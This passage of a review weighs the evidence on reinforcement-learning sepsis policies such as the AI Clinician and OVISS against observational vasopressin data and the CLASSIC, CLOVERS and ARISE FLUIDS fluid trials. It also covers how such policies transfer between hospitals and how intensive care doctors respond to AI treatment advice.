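A small Spanish-led study, *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026), shows how easily a concordance comparison can favour a rule. The rule, which came from a hospital protocol and involved no machine learning, was to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min and not before. Mortality was 30.6% among the 98 of 155 patients whose care followed the protocol and 52.6% among the others. After adjustment, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high when staff departed from the protocol (1.08 to 4.85).

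The protocol would forbid many of the early starts that OVISS recommends, yet agreement with either rule was associated with fewer deaths. In the hospital study, this may be because nearly two thirds of the patients counted as correctly treated had shock that stayed relatively mild. These 63 patients never received vasopressin because they never reached the threshold for it. Of the 54 patients who did receive the drug, 35 started it at the right time and 19 started too early.

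In the other group, 38 of the 57 patients had reached the threshold but had not received vasopressin. Adjusting for the SOFA score and similar measures corrects part of this imbalance, but de Nadal warns that the rest may remain. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, was more common in patients who started vasopressin early (47.4%) than in those from whom staff had withheld it (13.2%), but only 19 patients had started early.

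### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Three large randomised trials have since compared treatment strategies that differ in the same way.

CLASSIC (Meyhoff and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2022) enrolled 1,554 patients with septic shock who were already in European intensive care units and had received at least a litre of fluid. Patients in the restrictive group received more fluid only for specific reasons, such as very high lactate or very low blood pressure. CLOVERS, published in the same journal in 2023, enrolled 1,563 patients in the United States earlier in their illness, within hours of the first sign of low blood pressure. Its restrictive group received vasopressors earlier, more often and for longer than the other group.

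ARISE FLUIDS, published in June 2026, took place in emergency departments. According to MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, the trial enrolled 1,000 adults at 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. It randomly assigned 499 to less fluid with early vasopressors and 501 to more fluid with later vasopressors, for at least 6 hours and up to 24. According to Critical Care Reviews' *ARISE FLUIDS*, a pilot trial, REFRESH, had shown that emergency staff could carry out such a strategy, but it was too small to measure effects on patients' recovery.

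| Trial | Difference in treatment | Main outcome | Result, restrictive against liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC | median 1.8 against 3.8 litres in intensive care | death within 90 days | 42.3% against 42.1% (difference 0.1 points, −4.7 to 4.9) |
| CLOVERS | about 2.1 litres less in 24 hours | death before discharge home, by day 90 | 14.0% against 14.9% (difference −0.9 points, −4.4 to 2.6) |
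| ARISE FLUIDS | less fluid and earlier vasopressors for 6 to 24 hours | days alive and out of hospital to day 90 | no survival benefit |

At the usual level of confidence, CLASSIC and CLOVERS rule out a benefit of more than about 5 percentage points from the restrictive strategy. The AI Clinician's estimated value, which was roughly converted into survival earlier, implied that hospital mortality would fall by about 14 percentage points. If the program's advantage came mainly from its general preference for vasopressors over fluid, these trials contradict an effect that large.

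These trials did not test the program itself, which recommends a combination of doses every four hours and sometimes recommends more fluid than doctors gave. Most of its patients never received a vasopressor, whereas everyone in CLASSIC was in septic shock. The additional vasopressor it recommends is mostly at low doses, which the trials did not compare separately. As with vasopressin, a policy could still help by choosing the right patients for each strategy. But the trials found no harm on average from giving less fluid, so they provide no reason to call the program's general preference dangerous.

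### Moving a policy to another setting

A hospital that wants to use a learned policy will usually have to take one trained elsewhere. Roggeveen and colleagues (2021), in *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model*, trained a sepsis policy on MIMIC and applied it to intensive care records from Amsterdam. Patients and clinicians' habits differed markedly between the two datasets, but the policy scored higher than the clinicians in off-policy evaluation on both. A policy of no treatment can also score higher than ordinary care under this method, so the result could reflect a bias present in both evaluations rather than a policy that works in both places.

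Shock often begins in the emergency department. In OVISS, the California and Pittsburgh data include care there, but the MIMIC-IV and eICU data cover only intensive care. If a patient has been in shock for five hours before reaching the unit, her sixth hour of shock can appear in intensive care data as her first. Time since the onset of shock is among the OVISS rule's most influential inputs, so the same patient could receive different advice depending on where her record begins. A policy trained only on intensive care data would also have no examples of the first litre of fluid or the first hour of norepinephrine, the decisions that emergency doctors most often face.

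### What doctors do with the advice

Even a good policy helps only if doctors follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested how 86 intensive care doctors responded to such advice. Each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patient cases on a computer. In some cases they also saw other doctors' doses, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a simple list of the inputs that had influenced it. The AI recommendation changed their prescriptions significantly. Adding the explanation did not increase its influence, and doctors who said they found the explanations useful were no more influenced by them.

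In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman and colleagues studied 24 intensive care clinicians who used a program's sepsis recommendations on real patient cases. Many neither accepted nor rejected all the advice. They might accept the vasopressor recommendation but refuse the fluid, or wait a few hours before deciding. This is sensible, but it means that patients receive a treatment that no off-policy evaluation has assessed, because the program's estimated value assumes that clinicians follow its policy at every step.

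Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward while they received safe and unsafe recommendations. The physicians looked longer at the unsafe ones, which suggests that they noticed something wrong. They did not look more at the accompanying explanations, which therefore seem to have done little to help them judge the advice. In all three studies the doctors faced recorded or simulated patients and had no other work, so they might accept more or less of the advice on a busy night.

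### A trial now recruiting

The Cleveland Clinic is running CASPER-Pilot, a trial of early against standard vasopressin in septic shock with a planned 300 patients. Software inside the hospital's record system randomises the patients, according to Decentrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, updated in March 2026. The trial mainly tests whether such software can produce two groups that start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. The registry summary does not mention a learned policy. Like VASSPR, the pilot concerns the timing of the drug, and 300 patients are too few to show an effect on survival unless it is very large.
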